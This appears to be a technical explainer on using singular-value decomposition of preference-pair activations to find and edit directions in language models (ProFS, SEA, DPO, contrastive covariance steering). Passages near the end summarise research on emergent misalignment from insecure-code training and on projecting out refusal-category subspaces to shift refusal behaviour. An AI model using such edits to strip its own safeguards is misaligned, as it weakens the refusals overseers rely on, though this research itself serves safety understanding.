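# Using singular-value decomposition of preference pairs to find and edit subspaces in language models

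## Preference pairs, activations and singular-value decomposition

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. Developers usually change its behaviour by further training. They collect preference pairs, which are pairs of texts (usually two answers to the same prompt) with one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred, and adjust the model's weights in many small gradient steps to minimise a loss. Singular-value decomposition (SVD) of preference pairs is a way to change the model without that training. Developers run the texts through the model, record the vectors it computes internally, find the few directions along which the vectors for dispreferred text differ from those for preferred text, and edit the model with a fixed matrix built from those directions. A closed-form formula gives the matrix, so there is no loss to minimise.

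The method needs little data. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) used 500 pairs for ProFS, which edits a model's weights to make its output less toxic, and 2,000 for the trained method it was compared with. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported that SEA, which edits the model's internal vectors while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, noticeably improved truthfulness and fairness with 25 demonstrations.

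### What an MLP block adds to the stream

Both methods work on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector of *D* numbers. In the 24-layer version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, *D* is 1,024. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector is a running sum that includes all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is either the stream's value for one token at one layer or a vector that a block outputs. After the last layer, the model multiplies the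 stream by a matrix *E* of output embeddings, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

An MLP block consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function *f* between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a lookup table. With bias terms left out, and with *W* for the matrix of values,

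$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,W = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,w_i .$$

The block takes the dot product of the incoming vector *x* with every row $k_i$ of the key matrix, passes each result through *f*, and uses the outputs as weights in a sum of the rows $w_i$ of the value matrix. Each key detects some pattern in the text so far, and the block adds the corresponding value to the stream when that pattern is present.

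The early evidence was good for the keys but weaker for the values. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, Geva and her co-authors sampled ten keys per layer and had graduate students inspect the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. If a value stores a prediction, its top-ranked token should match the word that actually follows in the key's strongest example. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the later layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

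A second study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), had more success by looking for concepts instead of exact next words. Annotators looked for a common theme among the 30 tokens that each value vector promotes most. In GPT-2, the themes (drinks, units of measurement, relative pronouns) covered 36.7% of the tokens, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. Turning up the weights of ten value vectors also cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half. These models date from 2019, but the decomposition is still used, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose title compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained specifically to split activations into readable features.

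So there is some empirical reason to say that the value matrix writes concepts into the stream. For editing, the algebra matters more. Apart from a constant bias, whatever an MLP block adds to the stream is a weighted sum of its value vectors. Strip every value vector of its component along some direction, and the weighted sum has no component along that direction either, whatever the input. An edit to the key matrix carries no such guarantee, because the nonlinear function stands between the keys and the stream. (The attention blocks can of course still write along the direction.)

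### The assumption that concepts are directions

Removing a direction is only useful if the unwanted behaviour lies along one direction or a few. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version looks false, because GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and several models represent numbers along a spiral. The weak version is hard to falsify, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as one of the nonlinear features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family".

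Lee and colleagues want every claim that a representation is linear tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows why. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of a model of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's. The representation was linear, but in a feature that the researchers had not thought of first.

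A successful probe shows that one can decode the information from the activations, but an edit depends on the model using the probe's direction to produce its output. The only real test of that is to intervene on the direction and look at the output.

The survey lists positive results for toxicity and truthfulness in several models from 2019 to 2024, including GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, so the linearity assumption is reasonable for those behaviours. It is less safe for social bias. Qiu and colleagues saw no clean linear separation for it in LLaMA-2's activations, so they built a nonlinear variant of SEA. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, and there is no settled explanation for this difference.

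### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

To interpret a direction *u*, researchers usually treat it as if it were the final state of the stream. They multiply it by the output embeddings to get a score $e_j \cdot u$ for every token *j*, then list the tokens with the highest scores. Uppaal and colleagues did this in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium with directions extracted from 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The top tokens for the two directions with the largest singular values were swear words and insults. Those for the third included "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and those for the fourth included "nation", "globalization" and "empire". For the average activation of the non-toxic texts, the top tokens were commas, "and" and "the". This suggests that the first two directions are candidates for removal and that the others carry ordinary content.

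This check takes little compute, but it is rough. It assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last. Geva, Schuster and colleagues called this assumption naive and suggested that it might explain why their lower-layer values matched nothing. People also sometimes find themes in word lists that have none, which is why the 16% figure for random vectors matters. Finally, the procedure that produces these directions does not distinguish *u* from −*u*, so the lowest-scoring tokens matter as much to the reading as the highest-scoring ones.

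### SVD and projection

That procedure is SVD. For each of *N* pairs, subtract the preferred activation from the dispreferred one, and stack the results as the rows of a difference matrix *T* with *N* rows and *D* columns. SVD factorises it as

$$T = U\Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of *V*, called right singular vectors, are directions in activation space, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Together, *U* and Σ record how far each pair extends along each direction. The factorisation is useful because it ranks the directions. Among all unit vectors, $v_1$ has the largest sum of squared dot products with the rows of *T*, and that sum is $\sigma_1^2$. The next vector, $v_2$, has the largest sum among unit vectors perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. Keeping only the top *k*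 directions gives the closest rank-*k* approximation to *T*.

To project onto the subspace that these *k* directions span, put them side by side in a matrix $V_k$ and form

$$P = V_kV_k^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_iv_i^\top .$$

*Px* is the part of a vector *x* inside the subspace, and *x* − *Px*, or (*I* − *P*)*x*, is what remains after projecting away from the subspace. Authors often omit the *k* and write $P = VV^\top$. If all *D* directions are included, *P* is the identity matrix and projecting onto the subspace changes nothing.

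A case with two dimensions and three pairs shows the whole procedure. Let the rows of *T* be (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). Two of the pairs differ along the same line and the third differs slightly in another direction. SVD gives $v_1$ = (0.6, 0.8) with a singular value of about 11.2, and $v_2$ = (0.8, −0.6) with a singular value of 1, so the top direction accounts for 125/126 of the squared total. Keep that one direction, so that *k* = 1:

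$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

A new activation *x* = (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with $v_1$, so its projection onto the direction is *Px* = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Projecting away from the direction leaves (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with $v_1$. The component of *x* along the other axis is unchanged. ProFS applies *I* − *P* to the value vectors. SEA decomposes covariance matrices instead of *T* and builds its projections from left singular vectors, as $UU^\top$, but the geometry is the same.

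Removing a concept by projection predates large language models. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They took ten pairs such as *she* and *he*, found that a single principal component explained most of the variance in the differences, and subtracted it from words that should be neutral. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, stacked the pair differences into a matrix and took its top right singular vectors, which for pairs is essentially the same calculation. ProFS takes its difference matrix from them, although they used theirs in a training penalty and not as a direct edit. They also cited Gonen and Goldberg's warning that neutral words keep nearly the same arrangement after the gender direction is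 removed, so a classifier can still detect the bias. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, likewise found one projection insufficient. Their method trains a linear classifier for the attribute, projects onto its nullspace (the directions that the classifier ignores), and repeats with a new classifier. In the experiments of *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), however, one projection computed from means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it disturbed the rest of the space less. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, removed the need for a classifier. Their spectral attribute removal uses matrix decomposition to find the directions that covary least with the protected attribute and projects onto those. Ziser and Cohen also co-wrote SEA, which descends from this method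 and adds a second matrix for the behaviour one wants to keep.

### Direct preference optimization

The trained method in Uppaal and colleagues' comparison is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model. For a prompt *x*, each answer *y* has an implicit reward,

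$$R(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr),$$

and with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model before training. The difference between the two logarithms is the log ratio of these probabilities, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The factor β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model near the reference. The logistic function σ (not a singular value here) converts the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$, using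 the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which only that difference matters. 𝔼 denotes the average over the dataset.

Before training, both log ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the dispreferred answer by 3, then the difference in rewards is 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

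A DPO gradient step raises the likelihood of the answer labelled as preferred and lowers the likelihood of the other. Each pair is weighted by the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards, which is 0.38 in the example. DPO therefore depends on every pair being labelled correctly. If an annotator had swapped the two labels, the order the model favours would count as wrong, so the weight would rise to 0.62 and the step would push the probabilities the wrong way. The more firmly the model has already learned the true preference, the more weight a mislabelled pair receives.

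## Choosing the pairs and the matrix to decompose

SVD returns a ranked list of directions for any matrix. Whether the top direction relates to toxicity or truthfulness depends on which pairs and layer the developer chose, how they turned each text into a single activation, and which matrix they used to contrast the two sides of the pairs.

### Layer and token

Uppaal and colleagues tried several ranges of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2, using each layer's own directions to edit that layer. Layers 15 to 24 worked best. The toxicity score of the output fell from 48% to 27%, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 75% and perplexity to 38.4. Editing all 24 layers barely changed toxicity and raised perplexity to 46. Because the directions and the edits came from the same layers, the results don't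 show whether early layers yield bad directions or are just more easily damaged by edits. Either way, they are a reason to start in the middle of the network or later. Qiu and colleagues also edit only the later layers, up to the last 21 of 32 in LLaMA-2-Chat-7B.

A text has one activation per token, but the matrix needs one per text. Qiu and colleagues use the last token's activation, the only one that can depend on the whole text. In the October 2026 preprint *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues average over all tokens. Uppaal and colleagues mention only "sentence embeddings" without specifying which method they use, although the choice matters for their data. In one of their printed pairs, the preferred text breaks off after the word "It" and the dispreferred text ends with a full stop. A difference of last-token activations would therefore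 include the difference between starting a sentence and finishing one. Averaging reduces the effect of these endings, but it also weakens the signal from a single insult in a long passage.

### Three ways to contrast the activations

For pair *i*, let $d_i$ be the activation for the dispreferred text and $p_i$ the one for the preferred text. The simplest contrast is the difference of means,

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i - p_i).$$

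This is one direction, and every label counts, because swapping the texts of a pair reverses the sign of its term.

ProFS decomposes *T*, whose rows in this notation are $t_i = d_i - p_i$. Its right singular vectors are also the eigenvectors of

$$T^\top T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i t_i^\top .$$

SVD uses the product of each difference vector with itself, so flipping a difference's sign doesn't change the directions it finds. SVD also gives more than one direction, which helps if the behaviour has several forms. Suppose half the pairs contrast insults with polite text, the other half contrast threats with polite text, and insults and threats lie along different axes. The difference of means gives a single direction between the two axes, whereas the top two singular vectors span both.

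SEA brings in a third activation $n_i$, which Qiu and colleagues call neutral and obtain by running the model on the prompt alone. It decomposes two cross-covariance matrices,

$$\Omega_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i d_i^\top, \qquad \Omega_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i p_i^\top .$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, and neither matrix subtracts one answer's activations from the other's, so anything the prompt determines, including its topic, can appear strongly in both matrices. Qiu and colleagues also assume that the activations average to zero. Otherwise, the formulas don't give covariances, because each matrix contains an extra term, the product of two average activations.

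### What the top singular direction responds to

A similar term appears in $T^\top T$, and there it is the useful part. Write each row as the mean difference plus a deviation, $t_i = m + e_i$. The deviations sum to zero by construction. Multiplying out gives

$$t_i t_i^\top = mm^\top + m e_i^\top + e_i m^\top + e_i e_i^\top ,$$

and when we average over the pairs, the two middle terms vanish. What remains is

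$$\frac{1}{N}T^\top T = C + mm^\top, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i e_i^\top ,$$

where *C* is the covariance of the differences. Along any unit direction *u*, the quantity that SVD maximises is therefore the variance of the differences along *u* plus the squared mean difference along *u*. A direction can score highly because the dispreferred text always lies on the same side of it, or because the two texts lie far apart on it with no consistent order. Toxicity should score in the first way. Topic, length and style can score in the second, and SVD has no means of telling the two apart.

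An example with two coordinates, toxicity and topic, shows how badly this can go. Take four pairs:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 1 & -3\\ 1 & 3\\ 1 & -3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^\top T = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 36\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a simple example with four preference pairs, each dispreferred text is one unit more toxic than its partner. The texts in each pair also differ in topic by three units, in one direction for two pairs and in the opposite direction for the other two. The top singular direction is pure topic, with a singular value of 6 against 2 for toxicity, so an edit with *k* = 1 would remove topic and leave toxicity unchanged. The difference of means is pure toxicity because the topic differences cancel. If the topics had differed by less than one unit, SVD would have put toxicity first. The top singular direction therefore matches the target only if paired texts differ more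 in the target than in anything else.

Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean from every row before the decomposition. In the example, this would change the rows to (0, 3) and (0, −3), and toxicity would disappear from the data. Subtracting the mean difference removes $mm^\top$ and leaves *C*, so the target remains only to the extent that its strength varies between pairs. (Uppaal and colleagues also describe a centring step, but it removes the direction of the average preferred activation, not *m*.) On real data the loss is usually partial. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean difference in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, and projecting out the directions they find still reliably changes the target behaviour.

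The case for decomposing *T* depends on the two texts of a pair sharing the same context. The statistical model behind ProFS assumes they do, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the context component and leaves only toxicity and random noise. In GPT-2, however, the editorial and political directions ranked third and fourth, which should not have happened if context had cancelled. Toxicity still ranked first, so it was strong enough in that dataset to stand out from the remaining context, but it may not be in others.

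### What each recipe leaves uncontrolled

The toxicity pairs come from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, as prompts. GPT-2 generated the preferred text by continuing each sentence with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. It generated the dispreferred text by continuing the same sentence under PPLM, which uses a simple classifier attached to the model to steer its output, here towards toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues instead say the preferred texts were taken from Wikitext itself, but their printed samples fit the original account. One preferred text ends in "to actors to actors", a loop typical of greedy decoding and unlikely in an encyclopedia.

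So the two sides differ in how the model generated them as well as in toxicity. They can also differ in subject after the shared opening. In one sample, the preferred text describes netball associations adopting a policy after a scandal, and the dispreferred text reports the cancellation of a tournament. That dispreferred text is not toxic at all, and neither is the one in another of the four samples. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dispreferred texts are not entirely toxic. A linear toxicity probe guided PPLM, so the procedure also favours text that a linear direction can pick out. A linear direction may not pick out toxic text written by people as well.

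For truthfulness, Qiu and colleagues sample questions from HaluEval, a dataset that gives each question a factual and a hallucinated answer. Sharing a question keeps the two answers on the same subject far better than sharing an opening phrase does. But true and invented answers could still differ systematically in length, level of detail or tone of confidence.

The bias pairs come from BBQ, a set of 29,246 questions covering 11 kinds of social bias. The pairs use the version whose context gives enough information to answer each question. The candidate answers typically name different people or groups, so the difference between two answers encodes which group one of them names. The correct answer agrees with the stereotype for some questions and contradicts it for others, so a contrast between correct and incorrect answers measures reading comprehension along with bias. This may partly explain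 why correct and incorrect answers do not separate cleanly in LLaMA-2's activations, although nobody seems to have tested that.

HH-Golden has a different problem, because GPT-4 wrote only the preferred answer in each pair. Every pair therefore also contrasts GPT-4's vocabulary, formatting and typical length with those of another model. GPT-4's answers replaced the preferred ones in an existing dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Uppaal and colleagues used 500 of the resulting pairs to edit Mistral 7B.

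A nuisance that has the same sign in every pair is harder to separate from the target than one whose sign varies. Suppose that every row of *T* is (1, 2), with harmlessness in the first column and GPT-4's style in the second. The difference of means is (1, 2), and the only singular direction with a nonzero singular value is that vector scaled to length one. No decomposition of this matrix can separate the two columns, because their ratio is the same in every row. Separating them requires other text in which the style varies and harmlessness does not.

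### Subtracting the scatter of other classes

Xenos and colleagues built Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) on that idea. It is a steering method: it adds a vector to the model's activations during inference to make the output express a concept. Instead of pairs, it takes texts sorted into several classes, one for the target concept *t* and the others for different concepts or neutral text. Each class *c* has a mean activation, and the average of these class means is the grand mean. With $\delta_c$ for the displacement of a class mean from the grand mean and $C_c$ for the covariance within the class, the scatter of the class is

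$$S_c = C_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top ,$$

which is the same identity as before, now applied to the activations of a class instead of to pair differences. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from that of the target:

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{N}_t} S_c .$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_t$ is the set of other classes, and *r* sets how heavily their scatter counts. The method finds the *k* perpendicular unit vectors, as columns of a matrix *W*, that maximise the trace of $W^\top A_t W$, which is the target's scatter inside the subspace minus *r* times the average scatter of the others. Because $A_t$ is symmetric, these vectors are its *k* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so one eigendecomposition finds them without training. The steering vector is $WW^\top\delta_t$, the projection of the target's displacement $\delta_t$ onto the subspace.

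In the toy example, suppose a toxic class and four neutral classes all have a topic variance of 9, and the toxic class lies one unit above the others on the toxicity axis. The toxic class then has a displacement of 0.8 from the grand mean, and each neutral class has a displacement of −0.2. The scatter of the toxic class is diag(0.64, 9), so its top direction is topic. Subtracting the neutral scatter, diag(0.04, 9), with *r* = 1 leaves diag(0.6, 0), whose top direction is toxicity.

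CCS would fail with only one neutral class, because the grand mean would lie halfway between the two classes. Their displacements from it would be equal and opposite, so the products $\delta\delta^\top$ would cancel at *r* = 1. A dataset of preferred and dispreferred texts has only two classes, so anyone adapting CCS to it should probably add others. In the preprint's experiments, 5 to 10 extra concepts gave most of the benefit. Performance peaked at 20 and declined at 50.

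To test the method against a known nuisance, Xenos and colleagues used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Then they compared the unprojected displacement $\delta_t$, the CCS vector, and an oracle method that was given the topic direction and removed it.

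| Vector built from the skewed set | AxBench score | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | 0.583 | – |

On the balanced set, the unprojected displacement had scored 0.565, so the skew lowered its score by 46%, compared with 12% for CCS. The unprojected vector lost more because it mostly encoded the topic, as the cosines show. CCS removed the topic without topic labels, using only the labels of the other concepts. This is good evidence that the method can remove a consistent nuisance, the kind that makes both the difference of means and SVD of *T* fail. However, this nuisance was relatively easy to remove because it was a single direction along which the other classes also varied. For GPT-4's style in HH-Golden, the other classes would vary in this way only if the developer supplied classes containing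 both GPT-4's writing and text from other sources.

The main experiments include a method close to SVD of *T*. It takes the top singular vector of the target activations after subtracting the mean of the contrasting class. On AxBench it scored 0.33 with Qwen3-8B and 0.44 with Gemma-2-9B, below the plain difference of means at 0.41 and 0.48. Projecting the difference of means onto the CCS subspace raised its score by 0.28 to 0.36 points across the three models tested. These comparisons concern adding one vector to activations, and removing a subspace from weights may behave differently. The singular vector was also at a disadvantage that ProFS does not have, because shared context could not cancel without pairing. Instructing the model to include the concept beat every steering method on AxBench, including CCS. CCS also needs enough text per class to estimate the scatter matrices, which is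 a drawback because these methods are attractive for working with small datasets. The preprint is only days old, and I know of no independent replication.

### Whether behaviours have separate directions

Topic is an obvious nuisance, and an editor will want to leave it out. A direction that the target shares with another behaviour is harder to deal with, because removing it changes both. Earlier work had found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) used SVD to look for shared directions that could explain why. He ran two datasets, one of insecure code and one of toxic answers, through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For each dataset, he subtracted the base activations from the instruction-tuned ones at the final layer and decomposed the resulting matrix.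 The top direction for toxic answers closely resembled the second direction for insecure code.

Giordani's evidence is too weak to establish his conclusion that the two kinds of safe behaviour share an internal mechanism. His rows contrast two models on the same text, so they contain everything that instruction tuning changed, including how the model handles a conversation. He did not subtract the mean, so the top direction may largely be the average effect of that tuning. He also did not include a comparison with harmless text, which would show whether the shared direction has anything to do with safety, and he did not remove the direction to see what happened.

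Sharma and colleagues did intervene, in six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset has five categories of request that a model might refuse: harmful, copyrighted, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. For each category they took differences between matched prompts at the last token and extracted a subspace of two directions. With the directions of two subspaces as the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$, the overlap between them is

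$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_1^\top B_2\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the double bars with the subscript *F* denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

The raw overlaps were high, in large part because of directions that track the final decision to refuse or comply. After the researchers removed two of these directions, the overlaps ranged from low to high. They then projected out one category's original subspace and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing over complying. This often affected other categories as much as the category itself. The effects were also lopsided in Gemma-2-9B, where removing the deceptive or malicious subspace affected the other categories broadly, while removing the harmful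 or the sexual one had more local effects.

Overlap was a poor predictor of the damage. Some pairs of categories barely affected each other despite high overlap, and others affected each other strongly despite low overlap. The large effects occurred mainly where the overlap was high and the edited subspace also lay close to the decision directions. The five categories are all kinds of refusal, so one should expect more sharing among them than between, say, toxicity and arithmetic. But the result undermines the natural precaution of making the edited subspace perpendicular to the directions one wants to protect. Xenos and colleagues cite a second 2026 paper, by Bhandari and colleagues on personality traits, for the same point that perpendicular directions do not guarantee independent behaviours.

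Another way to handle interference is to extract directions one after another. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method that learns each new steering vector from activations that already include the earlier shifts. Without this step, the method was much less successful at setting several traits at once. Someone removing two behaviours by projection could similarly edit the model to remove the first, run the texts through it again, and compute the second subspace from the new activations.

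### Checks before editing

Reading the top tokens is a rough check, but it catches gross failures. In Xenos and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, the difference of means for date-related programming gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the CCS vector gave fragments of code for handling dates. The check has to cover every direction in the edit. Uppaal and colleagues removed two directions from GPT-2 and ten from the larger models, but they print word lists only for GPT-2. If the larger models resemble GPT-2, some of those ten directions carry ordinary content.

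The next check is numerical. For each singular vector $v_j$, compute the projection $t_i \cdot v_j$ of every pair and correlate it with the difference in length between the two texts, and with any topic or format labels available. The identity above supplies another useful number. The share of a direction's strength that comes from the mean difference is

$$\frac{N\,(m\cdot v_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

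which lies between 0 and 1. In the four-pair example it is 1 for toxicity and 0 for topic, so it would have exposed the wrong choice at once. It has two blind spots. Wrong labels shrink *m* and make a good direction look bad, and a consistent nuisance such as GPT-4's style scores as well as the target does. The correlation with length can still expose the latter, if the pairs with the largest gap in length also have the largest projections.

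The last step is to repeat the extraction on a second sample. Uppaal and colleagues did this with another 500 texts, and the first two directions again appeared toxic. The words associated with the fourth changed from "nation" and "globalization" to "religions" and "ideologies", roughly as one would expect if that direction depends on the sample's topics. They also compared the projection matrices from different samples and found a very high correlation, even between 50 pairs and 500. For subspaces of equal rank, their measure is the square root of the overlap defined above. Two random planes in GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions would have an expected overlap of only 0.002, so chance cannot explain high agreement. A shared flaw can, however, because a second sample made the same way has the same nuisances. Pairs from a different source, such as toxic comments written by people, provide a harder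 test.

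## Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), called DeTox in an earlier version of the paper, edits the model one layer at a time. In each layer it edits, it projects the MLP value vectors away from that layer's toxic directions. The developer has to supply the preference pairs and choose the first layer to edit, $L_0$, and the rank *k*.

### The algorithm

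For every layer from $L_0$ to the last, Uppaal and colleagues do the following:

1. Run both texts of every pair through the model and record one activation per text. Stack the dispreferred activations as the rows of $X_d$ and the preferred ones as the rows of $X_p$.
2. Subtract them to get the raw difference matrix, $T^0 = X_d - X_p$.
3. Average the rows of $X_p$ to get the mean preferred activation μ, and remove its direction from every difference: $T = T^0(I - P_\mu)$, where $P_\mu = \mu\mu^\top/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.
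4. Compute the SVD of *T* and build $P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_iv_i^\top$ from the first *k* right singular vectors.
5. Replace the layer's value matrix *W* by (*I* − *P*)*W*.

Uppaal and colleagues don't specify in the paper which token's activation step 1 uses, but on the project page they say it is the last token's, so differences in how the two texts end affect $T^0$.

In step 5 the value vectors are the columns of *W*. In the lookup-table formula they were the rows, so there the same edit is *W*(*I* − *P*). The Hugging Face library stores GPT-2's value vectors as rows and Mistral's as columns. Because *P* is *D* × *D* and *W* isn't square, multiplying on the wrong side causes an error instead of silently damaging the model.

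All the activations come from one pass through the original model, so the directions for layer 20 are computed with layers 15 to 19 still unedited. A more careful version would edit one layer and run the texts again before editing the next, but it would probably gain little. Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 11 to 24 of GPT-2 separately and added up the resulting changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. The totals were nearly the same as the changes from editing all the layers together.

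The procedure took 16 seconds for GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs on one graphics card. The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the edited model needs no extra computation per token, and Uppaal and colleagues call it a drop-in replacement for the original. SEA, by contrast, has to apply its projection every time the model runs. Nobody can recover the old weights from the new ones alone, because the projection destroys what it removes. Reversing the edit requires the original file, or at least the *k* products $v_i^\top W$ for each layer.

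### What can still write along the direction

The edit only stops an edited layer's value vectors from writing along the directions removed at that layer. The attention blocks, the token embeddings and the MLP blocks below $L_0$ can still write along those directions. In models such as GPT-2, the constant bias of each MLP block can too, because the formula doesn't change it. An edited block can also write along a direction removed at another layer, to the extent that the two layers' subspaces differ.

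Suppose the lower MLP blocks add 2 to the residual stream along some toxic direction, the attention blocks add 1 and the upper MLP blocks add 3. If the edit removes the upper MLP blocks' contribution and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6 to 3. To bring it to zero, a developer would have to project the direction out of the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

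The edited models behave as if some of the direction remains. After editing Mistral 7B with the toxicity pairs, Uppaal and colleagues asked it for the history of a common swear word, and it gave an etymology that spelled out the word. It also wrote the start of an educational text on why slurs cause harm. They present these answers as evidence that the edit preserves the model's knowledge of toxic language for harmless uses. They may be right, but two prompts are weak evidence, and an edit that only weakens the direction would produce the same answers.

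### The factor model

Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which is a statistical model that treats each observation as a sum of a few hidden components. Each activation consists of a multiple of the corpus mean μ, a context part, and noise. A toxic text has a toxic part as well:

$$d_i = a_i\,\mu + Bf_i + \tilde B\tilde f_i + u_i, \qquad p_i = a_i'\,\mu + \tilde B\tilde f_i + u_i' .$$

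The *k* columns of *B* are the toxic directions, and $f_i$ holds the amount of each in the text. $\tilde B\tilde f_i$ is the context, which the two texts share. The scalars $a_i$ and $a_i'$ can differ, because one text may lie further along μ than the other. Subtracting cancels the context:

$$t_i = d_i - p_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\mu + Bf_i + (u_i - u_i') .$$

Projecting away from μ then cancels the first term, because $(I - P_\mu)\mu = 0$. What remains is

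$$(I-P_\mu)\,t_i = B^*f_i + g_i, \qquad B^* = (I-P_\mu)B ,$$

where $g_i$ is the difference of the two noise terms with its component along μ removed. Without noise, and with pairs varied enough to include all *k* toxic directions, the top *k* singular vectors would span exactly the same subspace as the columns of $B^*$. With noise the match is approximate, and it improves as the toxic signal grows relative to the noise. Note that the procedure recovers $B^*$ and not *B*. If a toxic direction lies partly along μ, that part of it stays in the model.

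The shared context is the model's weakest assumption, for the same reasons that nuisance directions arise. The model also assumes that only the dispreferred text has a part of its own, which matters when the preference is about something other than toxicity. For toxicity this is reasonable, since polite text mostly just lacks insults. The assumption also tolerates imperfect pairs. If a preferred text is slightly toxic, the difference between the two amounts still lies within the span of *B*, and if a dispreferred text isn't toxic at all, its row contributes only noise.

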